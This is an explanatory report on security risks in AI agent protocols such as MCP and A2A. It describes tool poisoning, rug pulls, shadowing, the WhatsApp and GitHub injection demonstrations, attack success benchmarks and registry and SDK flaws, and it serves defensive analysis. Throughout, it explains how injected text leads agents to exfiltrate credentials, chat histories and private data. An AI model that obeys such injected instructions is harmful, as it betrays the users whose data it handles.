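# Interoperability standards and attack surface in AI agent ecosystems

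## What agent protocols connect, and how exposure is measured

A protocol is a set of rules that two programs follow when they exchange messages. It specifies which messages exist, what each one contains and what order they come in. An interoperability standard is a published protocol that lets systems from different makers work together without a custom connector for each pair. Email and the web run on such standards, and software companies have been writing them for AI agents since late 2024. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model with memory and access to tools, which are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft.

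Agents receive much of their input as ordinary text, and a shared protocol lets more people supply that text. Companies adopt the standards for this wider access, which is also why security researchers worry about them.

### Three standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications, such as ChatGPT, Claude or a code editor, to tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that offers access to, say, a company's calendar or database. The application fetches a list of tools from the server and calls them as the model requests. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

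MCP has grown very fast. A July release note from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. By mid-November, the tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) showed about 656 million downloads in 30 days for the Python and TypeScript kits alone, and 64,935 servers in the official registry. New registry listings rose from 173 in November 2025 to 16,264 in October 2026. Both counts are loose proxies for use, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and a listed server may have no users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives firmer evidence of use, reporting that Claude's directory held over 950 servers in July and that millions of people used them every day.

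The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google announced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Since August 2026, it has been hosted alongside MCP. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, explains that a client requests a task and a remote agent performs it, sharing its results but not its reasoning, memory or tools. The client learns about the remote agent from its agent card, a document listing its name, skills, address and login requirements, and then tracks the task until it ends. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, explain that MCP deals with what an agent can do, while A2A deals with which agent can handle a task.

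It is harder to say how widely companies use A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and names real deployments, such as Huawei's use of A2A between the assistant in its phone operating system and the agents inside apps. In *We Have All the Cards*, however, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for public agent cards and found 310. The two figures are compatible because A2A also allows private registries and direct configuration, which a probe of public addresses would miss. Most A2A traffic therefore probably runs between parties that already know each other, and the open market in which agents hire strangers is still small.

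V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is a family of standards for short radio messages on the road. SAE International and the IEEE publish the main American standards and ETSI publishes the European ones, while the telecoms body 3GPP specifies the cellular radio that some versions use. A car broadcasts its position, speed and heading several times a second to every receiver in range, and traffic lights and roadworks can broadcast too. Certificates let receivers check the messages' signatures. Volkswagen has built V2X into European models since the eighth-generation Golf of 2019, but most cars on the road still have no such radio. Like a card on the open web, a V2X message comes from a stranger by design, but it consists mostly of numbers in fixed fields and contains very little that a language model could follow as an instruction.

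### Injection and spoofing

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. Models are vulnerable to it because they receive the user's request and the material they are working on as one run of text, with no reliable mark of which parts are instructions to follow. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in data that the model reads for its task. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a recipe from a web page that includes a line asking AI readers to finish with a rhyme about turnips. If the agent adds the rhyme, the result is harmless, but someone other than the user has decided part of what the agent did.

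Spoofing means pretending to be another sender, or inventing a sender that does not exist. For example, a prankster could publish an agent card under the name of the town library's enquiry desk, even though the library has no agent. A client looking for the opening hours could find the card and get an answer, possibly a correct one, from somebody who is not the library. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes identity spoofing among agents to the use of self-assigned names or access keys, because nothing ties either to the developer, the code or the operator.

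A digital signature helps against spoofing because it lets the reader check who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it, but it does little against injection. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a legitimately published and correctly signed card may still contain false claims about the agent's abilities, or instructions aimed at the model that reads it.

### Five hundred connectors or sixty implementations

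A shared protocol reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. If ten AI applications are each to use fifty tools, and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write up to 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. The saving grows as the market does, because the first total is a product and the second is a sum. An eleventh application would need fifty more connectors without the protocol and one more implementation with it.

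Agents that delegate work to each other create a similar problem, because sixty agents form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. The Agentic AI Foundation says that engineers in supply chain and finance had to write code for each pairing of agents from different frameworks before those agents could hand over work, and had to start again with each new vendor.

A shared protocol also makes pairings possible that no developer chose. Under the old arrangement, each of the 500 possible pairings existed only if a developer built it, and that developer presumably had some idea of what the tool would return and what the application would do with it. With the protocol, sixty implementations make all 500 pairings possible at once, and an eleventh application adds fifty more with a single implementation. A Microsoft vice-president says in the Model Context Protocol release note that MCP let the company's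 agent platform scale "from dozens of integrations to thousands". A team is unlikely to examine thousands of integrations as closely as it once examined dozens.

Not all possible pairings are in use. In many MCP applications, a user or administrator must add a server before the model can call it. Vetted directories also narrow the choice. Claude's directory has 950 servers, a small fraction of the number in the open registry. These limits are weaker when software chooses the connections. A2A's backers advertise delegation without human involvement, and Zou and colleagues observe that agents form workflows whose permissions nobody can determine in advance. By comparison, a developer who writes a connector by hand at least knows which two systems it joins.

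### The attack surface measure

Counting pairings gives the number of possible connections, but not what each one gives access to or how hard it is to exploit. To assess those, security engineers use the concept of an attack surface, which covers all the ways an outsider can send input to a system or draw data out of it, weighted by the harm each allows. Michael Howard introduced the concept informally for Windows. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, at Carnegie Mellon University, then developed it into a measure with two colleagues.

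Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, divide what an attacker can use into methods (the functions of a program that take in or send out data), channels (the connections through which outsiders reach it) and data items (stored things, such as files, that both the program and an outsider can touch). Each item gets a ratio, its damage potential divided by the effort the attacker must spend to use it. The attack surface is then a set of three totals:

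( Σ damage ÷ effort over methods, Σ damage ÷ effort over channels, Σ damage ÷ effort over data items )

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over a function with administrator rights gains those rights. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, because a connection that accepts raw bytes restricts an attacker less than one that accepts only certain calls. For a data item, it depends on the type, because a file can hold executable code, while an entry in a settings registry cannot. In all three cases, effort means the work of obtaining the required access rights. The totals for methods, channels and data items stay separate, so one system can score better than another on channels and worse on methods.

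The measure's inventors acknowledge its limits. They meant it for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of one program. A large total means that an attacker who finds a bug will probably need less effort to exploit it and can do more damage, but it does not mean that there are many bugs. A smaller total is not always better. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which shrinks the attack surface but may leave the machine less secure.

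Suppose an agent can read one company's shared folder and send email in an employee's name. To put text before the model, an outsider must first get write access to the folder. The damage potential and the effort are both high, so their ratio is moderate. The company then gives the agent a tool that fetches web pages. This adds a method to the methods total that takes an attacker almost no effort to use, because anyone can publish a page. It also adds a connection to the open web to the channels total, and every page the agent might read to the data total.

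The new tool only fetches data, which seems to pose little risk by itself, but its results go to the same model that decides what to email. The 2007 measure counts a method as an indirect entry point if it receives outside data through another method. Before the change, an outsider could reach the email tool only through the folder. Now an outsider may be able to reach it through any web page, so the effort term for email falls sharply, even though the email tool has not changed. Adding the new tool's ratio to the old total is therefore not enough, because the old ratios also have to be recalculated.

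In practice, the measure is weakest for indirect entry points. Manadhata and colleagues had no software that could trace them automatically, and they describe their figures as under-approximations. That gap may be tolerable for a mail server, but most of an agent's attack surface is indirect, because nearly every tool result passes through the model before the next call. In a study of 177,436 MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein describes the same interaction in terms of web access and tools that can act. An agent is more likely to encounter injected instructions when it can reach the open web, and it can carry them out only if it has tools to act with. The share of tool use that went to acting tools, as estimated from downloads, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

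*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source AI agent, gives a newer formula meant to account for more of this. For each interface, it multiplies four quantities: the measured probability that an attack succeeds, the importance of what the attack reaches, the gain in privilege and the length of time the weakness stays open. It then adds up the products. The study also includes a term for "curvature", which is positive when each added capability raises exposure by more than the one before. This fits the web-page example better than a plain sum does. The drawback is that someone has to measure the probabilities by experiment, against an attacker of stated ability, and again whenever the model changes.

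Both formulas measure systems, and a protocol specification has no attack surface until a system implements it. One can compare a given agent's totals with and without the standard, but any difference can have several causes.

### Four sources of exposure

Some exposure comes from being connected at all. An agent that reads its owner's mailbox through a custom connector, without using any standard, still reads whatever people send to that mailbox. Exposure is of this kind if it would remain even when every connector was custom-made and every partner known. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe one such case, in which an attacker breaks into a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its agent card. A list of approved partners doesn't prevent this attack, because the provider is already on the list.

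*Being open to strangers* is a further step. In the other scenario, the attacker only has to register a new domain and publish an agent card at the address where clients look for one, without breaking into anything. A system that admitted only approved parties would keep this attacker out, but it would also lose the chance to deal with anyone new.

Some exposure comes from *the design of the particular standard*, and a different specification could remove it while keeping the same openness. A2A, for example, makes both authentication and the signing of agent cards optional. MCP's July 2026 revision addresses one such weakness by requiring clients to check which authorization server issued a response before they act on it. According to the Model Context Protocol project, this closes a hole that let one server pass for another.

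*Faulty implementation* means that the specification is sound but the code departs from it or has bugs of its own. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted 87 security advisories in the official MCP repositories between 1 January and 15 November 2026, 39 of them high or critical. Failure to follow the specification is also common. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a count by the directory APIs.io, found that 421 providers served an agent card and that 258 of the cards were conformant. A malformed card is not necessarily dangerous, but it does suggest that publishing a specification is not enough to get people to follow it.

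Separating design problems from implementation problems requires a convention, because much of the exposure depends on rules that a specification recommends but developers skip. Specifications use the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY to mark rules as required, recommended or optional. Breaking a MUST counts as an implementation fault, while exposure from skipping a SHOULD or MAY is attributed to the design, because the specification could have made the rule mandatory.

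Separating these causes raises two more exact questions about agents and their standards. How much of their exposure to injection and spoofing comes from connection and openness, and would therefore come with any standard that did the same job? How much comes from choices in the specifications and mistakes in the code that could still be fixed?

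## Tool descriptions and results that act as instructions

An MCP server supplies text to a model when it describes its tools to a newly connected application and when it returns the result of a tool call. Researchers have got models to follow instructions injected through both descriptions and results. MCP's own rules affect the risk from descriptions a good deal, and the risk from results much less.

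### A tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to a calendar server and a weather server, and asks whether it will rain during Thursday's picnic. When the application started, before the user asked this question, it sent each server a tools/list request. Each server replied with the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and may also describe them in words. The application copied all of this into the model's context, the text the model uses to produce a reply.

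The model reads the user's question alongside the tool descriptions and picks the calendar tool. It cannot run the tool itself, so it outputs the tool's name and inputs, and the application sends them to the server as a tools/call request. In many products, the user must click to confirm before the request is sent. The server finds the picnic and returns the time and place, which the application adds to the context. The model then requests a forecast in the same way and can answer once the forecast arrives.

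*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three points at which a server's text reaches the model unchecked. Tool descriptions arrive before the model starts on the task and influence which tool it picks. Input descriptions influence what it fills in, and results influence what it does next. The server's owner writes both kinds of description, but a result may contain text from anybody. For example, the notes in a calendar entry are written by whoever sent the invitation, and even an honest server returns them unchanged.

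The model has no reliable way to tell a description from a command, because a useful description is partly a command. The weather server's description might include directions to give the country with each place name, or to use a different tool for forecasts beyond a week. A model that ignored such directions would use the tool badly. A direction that serves the server's owner at the user's expense has the same form and appears in the same field. MCP does not limit the field's length or content, or give it a machine-readable security label. Shaikh and Montaruli tried to separate harmful descriptions from harmless ones with simple automatic checks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. The checks caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. They also flagged 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions, most of them from public servers, and six of those nine had only recommended a neighbouring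 tool.

Tool results are supposed to be data, but a model shouldn't always ignore instructions in them, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. For example, a user might ask an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared document, which the agent receives as a tool result.

### Three ways to abuse a description

*Tool poisoning* is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which connected the code editor Cursor to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read files holding the user's credentials and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed this instruction as well as adding the numbers. Cursor first showed a confirmation dialog, but it gave only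 a simplified name for the tool and hid the full input. The attack depends on the model reading the whole description while the user usually sees only a summary.

Trail of Bits, another security firm, confirmed that a tool description alone can be enough for an attack. Its *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a version that stays inactive until the user types an everyday phrase. The model then forwards the conversation so far to the attacker.

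In a *rug pull*, the server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The approval covers the tool, but the server can return different text the next time the application requests the tool list, so even a careful user may have accepted a description that the model no longer sees. Invariant Labs compares this to public package indexes such as Python's, where the maintainer of a harmless package can later upload a harmful version.

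*Shadowing* occurs when one server's description changes how the model uses a tool from another server. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that offered only a bogus adding tool, whose description contained a false rule about how email worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The adding tool never had to run, so a log of tool calls would list only the trusted email tool. The attack works because the application puts all the descriptions into one context, and nothing prevents a description from affecting how the model uses other tools.

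### The WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. In the attack, the user has connected an agent to a WhatsApp server and has also installed the attacker's server. The attacker's server offers a random fact of the day, and the user approves it. On its second launch, it supplies a new description that changes how the model uses WhatsApp's send function. The next message the user sends goes to the attacker's number with the chat history attached.

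The application never asked the user to approve the new description. It did ask the user to approve the outgoing message, but it showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the stolen history was past the right edge of the message field, with no visible scrollbar. WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection because the agent had the same access to the messages as the user. Running the attacker's server in an isolated environment would not have helped either, because its code did nothing harmful.

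Two days after the first post, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker needed only the WhatsApp number of a victim whose agent could list chats and send messages. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the attacker's message and leaked the victim's contacts. The user had no malicious tool to refuse, so the only approval step left was confirming the outgoing message. Invariant Labs found this version slightly harder to carry out and had to rewrite the injected text to fit the chat list. They suggest that training may lead models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

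The GitHub demonstration also delivered its instructions through a tool result. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public one. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker files an issue containing instructions, and an agent that reads it leaks data from the user's private repositories. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the demonstration exploited no bug in the server. The agent could read the private repositories because it was using the user's account.

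The programmer Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server provided all three, because it could read private repositories, read public issues and submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that anyone can see on a public repository. The remaining safeguard was the user's confirmation of each action. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would have prevented the leak, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This closes one common route for leaks, though a scan for credentials presumably misses other confidential text.

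### How often the attacks succeed

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of how often attacks using poisoned tools work. It used 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools, and each of its 1,348 test cases paired an ordinary request with one poisoned tool. An attack counted as successful if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it explicitly refused in less than 3% of cases.

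The most effective attacks altered an input to a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, perhaps because only one value in an otherwise expected call was wrong. Attacks also worked better when they were written for the place where they appeared. Wang and colleagues took injections that an older benchmark had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On one model, these succeeded in 0.1% of cases, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded in 41.8%. Together with the rewriting that Invariant Labs had to do for WhatsApp, this suggests that a low attack success rate may reflect a badly placed attack as much as a resistant model.

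Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to exploit because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for model size. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8b, a small model from Alibaba, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. But with reasoning on, the rate did not rise steadily with size. It was 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6% for the four sizes of Qwen3, from smallest to largest.

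Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven finished products in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, whereas MCPTox tested models through a standard pipeline. In November 2025, they connected each product to a malicious server on their own machines and tried four poisoned tools. They graded an outcome as unsafe if the attack went through undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if the product prevented it.

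| Client | Read secret files | Log the user's tool use | Create a disguised link | Download and run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
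| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe, and Cursor accounted for four of the five unsafe ones. Five of the seven products did not check tool descriptions at registration, and the other two checked them only partially. Huang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Desktop, which is correct only if its partial result on logging counts as a defence.

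They argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, since the same model gave different results in different products. The comparison does not settle this, because most of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 but Cursor ran several models under its default setting. Cursor's poor results could come from the software, the models or both. Some safe grades also had little to do with security design. The two command-line products passed the link test because a terminal does not display disguised links, and several others passed the file and script tests because the model refused.

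Shaikh and Montaruli separated the effect of the model from that of the software by running the same 18 models through 12 set-ups. Eleven of these were frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and one was a direct connection to the model. With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, which they ran on 22–24 July 2026, days before MCP's July revision came out. Each agent had access to a folder containing a planted secret, and a separate server recorded whether anything reached the attacker's address. Excluding errors and skipped runs, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

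Those successes varied in severity. In 64.9% of them, the agent issued a call that served the attacker, but the recording server received nothing. In 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's address without sending the secret, and in 12.1% the secret arrived. Theft was therefore confirmed in 255 of 9,215 valid runs, about 2.8%. The actual risk is probably higher, because many of the other calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server, which logged the request but sent nothing onward.

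The attack's success rate varied far more between models than between frameworks. Claude Fable 5 followed the attack in 0.4% of valid runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9%. The rate was 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 43.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

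Average attack success fell between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 set-ups. None of the 12 inspected the tool descriptions, and the two lowest rates had incidental causes. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2's was 4.6% because it seldom completed the outgoing call that the attack required. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, as reported in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), also found that the software around the model had little effect, explaining only 0.5% of the variance. However, the averages hide some interaction between model and software. Success against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. The study also did not cover the confirmation dialogs that finished products show their users, so it does not rule out Huang and colleagues' view that a well-designed client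 helps.

These figures do not measure how safe a model is in general. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in the July tests. Different attacks and set-ups could explain the gap. Poor tool use could too, since a model that handles tools badly will also carry out fewer attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack. The scenarios also came from published techniques, which may have been in the newest models' training data.

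A model's resistance to manipulative wording also does little to stop attacks that work by other means. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related scheme, in which web pages offer tools to agents, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three newer models. In five conditions that relied on how a tool was described, the average attack success rate was lower for the newer models in three and level in two. In two conditions that exploited the protocol itself, the average was 100% for the older models in both, and 94% and 100% for the newer ones.

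### How much of this comes from MCP

Willison says the main weakness is in the models, which act on any text that sounds convincing, but he also faults MCP for making dangerous combinations of tools easy to assemble. Many other critics treat these attacks as a fault in MCP itself. Two studies have tried to measure how much MCP contributes to the problem by giving models similar tools with and without it, and their headline results conflict.

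*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B through direct tool calls and through MCP, using the same tools and injected text for both. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time through direct calls and 52.8% through MCP. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,250 scenarios on seven models and found that attacks succeeded more often through direct calls (73.5%) than through MCP (62.59%).

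Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies counted different kinds of attacks. Gasmi and colleagues included conventional software attacks, such as malformed data and overloading, and direct calls did worse on those. On attacks aimed at the language model, they too found MCP more exposed. Both studies found that MCP makes injection somewhat worse, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much. Both used models that their makers have since replaced.

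The 78.3% attack success rate that circulates in the press for agents with five connected servers also comes from Maloyan and Namiot. They put one server under an attacker's control and varied the total number of servers. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The last figure is the chance that an attack works on models from 2024 when one of the five servers is already hostile, not the chance that someone with five servers will be attacked. The upward trend is more informative than that figure, and it is consistent with how shadowing works, since each extra server adds tools that a hostile description can misdirect.

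The causes are clearer in the demonstrations than in the averages. In the GitHub attack and the second WhatsApp attack, none of the servers was malicious, and the harmful text came from a stranger's message. A private connector to either service would have given the same model the same text, so this exposure comes from connecting the model to the service, not from MCP.

MCP increases exposure to poisoned tool descriptions because the server's owner writes the description and can change it later, whereas the application's own developer usually writes the description for a private connector. No standard could remove this exposure entirely, since an open market in tools relies on strangers to describe what their tools do. MCP could still have reduced it by limiting the length of descriptions, or by moving part of each description into fixed fields that a program can check. The model would then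 have less guidance and might choose tools badly.

Silent changes to tool descriptions are the most clearly avoidable part of this exposure. Invariant Labs proposed in April 2025 that clients store a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, and ask again if the text changes. Users would see more approval dialogs, because honest servers also update their descriptions, but the market would stay as open as before. Shaikh and Montaruli found no such check in any of the frameworks they tested and no rule in MCP that requires one, so this part of the exposure counts as a matter of design.

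When the problem was reported to them, the maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the proper protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They have a point about notifications, since a hostile server would not send one. But a fingerprint does not depend on the server's cooperation, and review of tool calls failed in the WhatsApp demonstration. The other vendors also declined to treat the reports as flaws in their products. LangChain replied that its library should pass on what the server supplies, and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

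Responsibility for attacks that cross from one server to another is harder to assign, because the mixing of information that allows them also makes agents useful. Maloyan and Namiot found that with no barrier between servers, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. When the user had to approve each transfer between servers, the rates were 31.7% and 87.4%. With all transfers blocked, they were 8.7% and 61.8%. MCP could have required user approval with a modest drop in completed tasks, although the measured benefit assumes that users read what they approve. Blocking all transfers prevents about a third of the work that people connect several tools to do.

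Maloyan and Namiot also designed an extension to MCP that certifies servers, authenticates messages, labels where requests come from and restricts transfers. It lowered the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. This may overstate the benefit, because the result for cross-server attacks equals the rate with all transfers blocked, whereas the extension asks the user by default. They attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to instructions in content that an agent had legitimately retrieved, which they think a protocol cannot fix.

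## Shared registries, shared code and repeated flaws

A developer who builds an MCP server usually starts from a software development kit, which handles the protocol's messages, and may copy parts of a published example. Users then find the server by name in a registry or package index. This sharing is worthwhile because one kit or registry can serve everyone who follows the standard. But a fault in a shared component can affect thousands of servers built by unrelated developers.

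### From a name to a running program

Applications rely on names to find both a server's code and its tools. When a user installs a server, the application's settings often contain only a package name, and an index such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, supplies whatever code the publisher has put under that name. Later, when the model calls a tool by name, the application must match that name to the connected server that offers the tool.

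If a user connects a recipe server and a library server that both offer a tool called "search", the application might send a call to the server it loaded first or to the one it loaded last. It could also prevent the clash by putting the server's name in front of each tool's name. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that clients often have no unique identifiers for tools and no strict rule for choosing between them. A malicious server can then receive calls meant for another server by offering a tool with the same name. Some agent software also searches public registries for tool names automatically, and the NSA says attackers have used name collisions to make such software load their code.

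When two tools share a name, a call can go to the wrong one even if the model makes no mistake. Such collisions are easier to prevent than poisoned tool descriptions because ordinary software can compare names. The Pydantic AI framework already rejects duplicates. MCP could require every client to do the same, or to attach the server's name to each tool, without excluding any server from the market. This part of the exposure therefore comes from the standard's design.

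Counterfeit packages are harder to prevent with a rule. In September 2025, researchers found a backdoor in postmark-mcp, an npm package named after the email service Postmark. The security company CloudSEK calls it the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026), OX Security reports that it submitted a malicious trial entry to 11 MCP registries and that nine accepted it. The trial shows that most of these registries had weak entry checks, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the entry.

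Thorough checks would take a lot of work because the official registry gained about 525 new listings a day in October 2026. A registry could stop many impersonators by confirming that a publisher controls the company name it uses. But a stranger could still publish a harmful server under a new name, and an open market has to accept new names.

Genuine servers can also harm their users. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so the attacker needed no passwords. Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because the server really was Mittwald's.

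### Flaws in kits, test tools and examples

MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test servers before releasing them, had a flaw publicly listed as CVE-2025-49596. The NSA explains that Inspector accepted unverified input, which let attackers run their own code through it. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A developer's computer is a valuable target because it often holds the credentials and source code for several servers.

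Other common components have had serious flaws. CloudSEK lists one in mcp-remote, a package with nearly half a million downloads, that also let attackers run code and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (September 2026) describes a flaw in the official Python kit through which a malicious server could redirect an OAuth exchange and steal the credentials. OAuth is the web standard that lets users grant a program limited access through a token instead of a password. The project fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

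Attackers are already exploiting some of these components. On 2 September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an MCP flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for the first time. The flaw was in LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to language models. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) explains that the login check "failed open", letting through requests it should have refused. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by the security company Wiz recorded attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

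OX Security's main finding in April 2026 concerned a deliberate feature of the official MCP development kits. An application can reach an MCP server over the web, or it can use a mode called stdio, which starts the server on the same machine by running a command from the application's settings. OX found products in which outsiders could influence those settings, and anyone who controls the command can run whatever they like. In most of the ten cases that received CVE numbers, attackers could get in through the product's own user interface. In the code editor Windsurf, they could use prompt injection, without any click from the user. OX also ran commands on six live services, and its researchers told ITPro that these belonged to real companies with paying customers (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*).

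OX asked Anthropic to restrict the kits to approved commands, or to commands declared in a manifest. Anthropic declined and, by OX's account, replied that the behaviour was by design and a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the input.

Anthropic has a point, because an application that starts local programs has to get the command from somewhere, and the kit can't detect whether a stranger supplied it. OX's headline figures make the problem look larger than its evidence shows. The 150 million downloads include everyone who fetched the kits, but OX itself says the danger arises when user input reaches the command settings. Still, Anthropic's answer means every team has to discover the danger for itself, and at least ten projects had not dealt with it. A list of approved commands would probably help, although one of OX's ten cases bypassed such a list in a framework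 called Upsonic.

Copied code also doesn't receive fixes automatically. A developer whose server loads a kit as a package can get a fix by updating the package, but one who pasted in part of an example has to notice the fix and repeat it by hand. CloudSEK lists three flaws in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control program, which attackers could combine to run code. The NSA says many popular servers, including some that handle files and databases, no longer have active maintainers. Developers who copied code from those servers may never get a fix to repeat.

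### The same flaw in five organisations

Separately written code can still contain the same flaws. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that five organisations had each fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five flaws.

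The flaw is called server-side request forgery. Suppose a museum runs an MCP server with a tool that fetches web pages for agents. The server sits inside the museum's network, so it can also open pages that outsiders can't, such as the staff rota. If the tool accepts any address, a stranger who can steer an agent, for instance through prompt injection, can get the server to fetch the rota. If the server runs on a rented cloud machine, the same trick can expose the machine's credentials.

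Blocking a list of internal addresses is not enough to stop a server from connecting to them. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes two ways around such a block. A domain name can point to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. An allowed page can also redirect the server to a forbidden address. The draft would therefore require servers to check the address when they connect and again after every redirect. It also recommends limits on outgoing connections that work even if the server's own checks fail.

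Google's database toolbox server was only partly defended. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, it cleaned up user-controlled inputs but did not restrict redirects safely. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.0. At JPMorgan, one of two tools for fetching content checked addresses against an approved list, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Weaviate's fix restricted part of its software to Google's own hosts. When Stanciuc's article appeared, Syed said that five US federal servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings.

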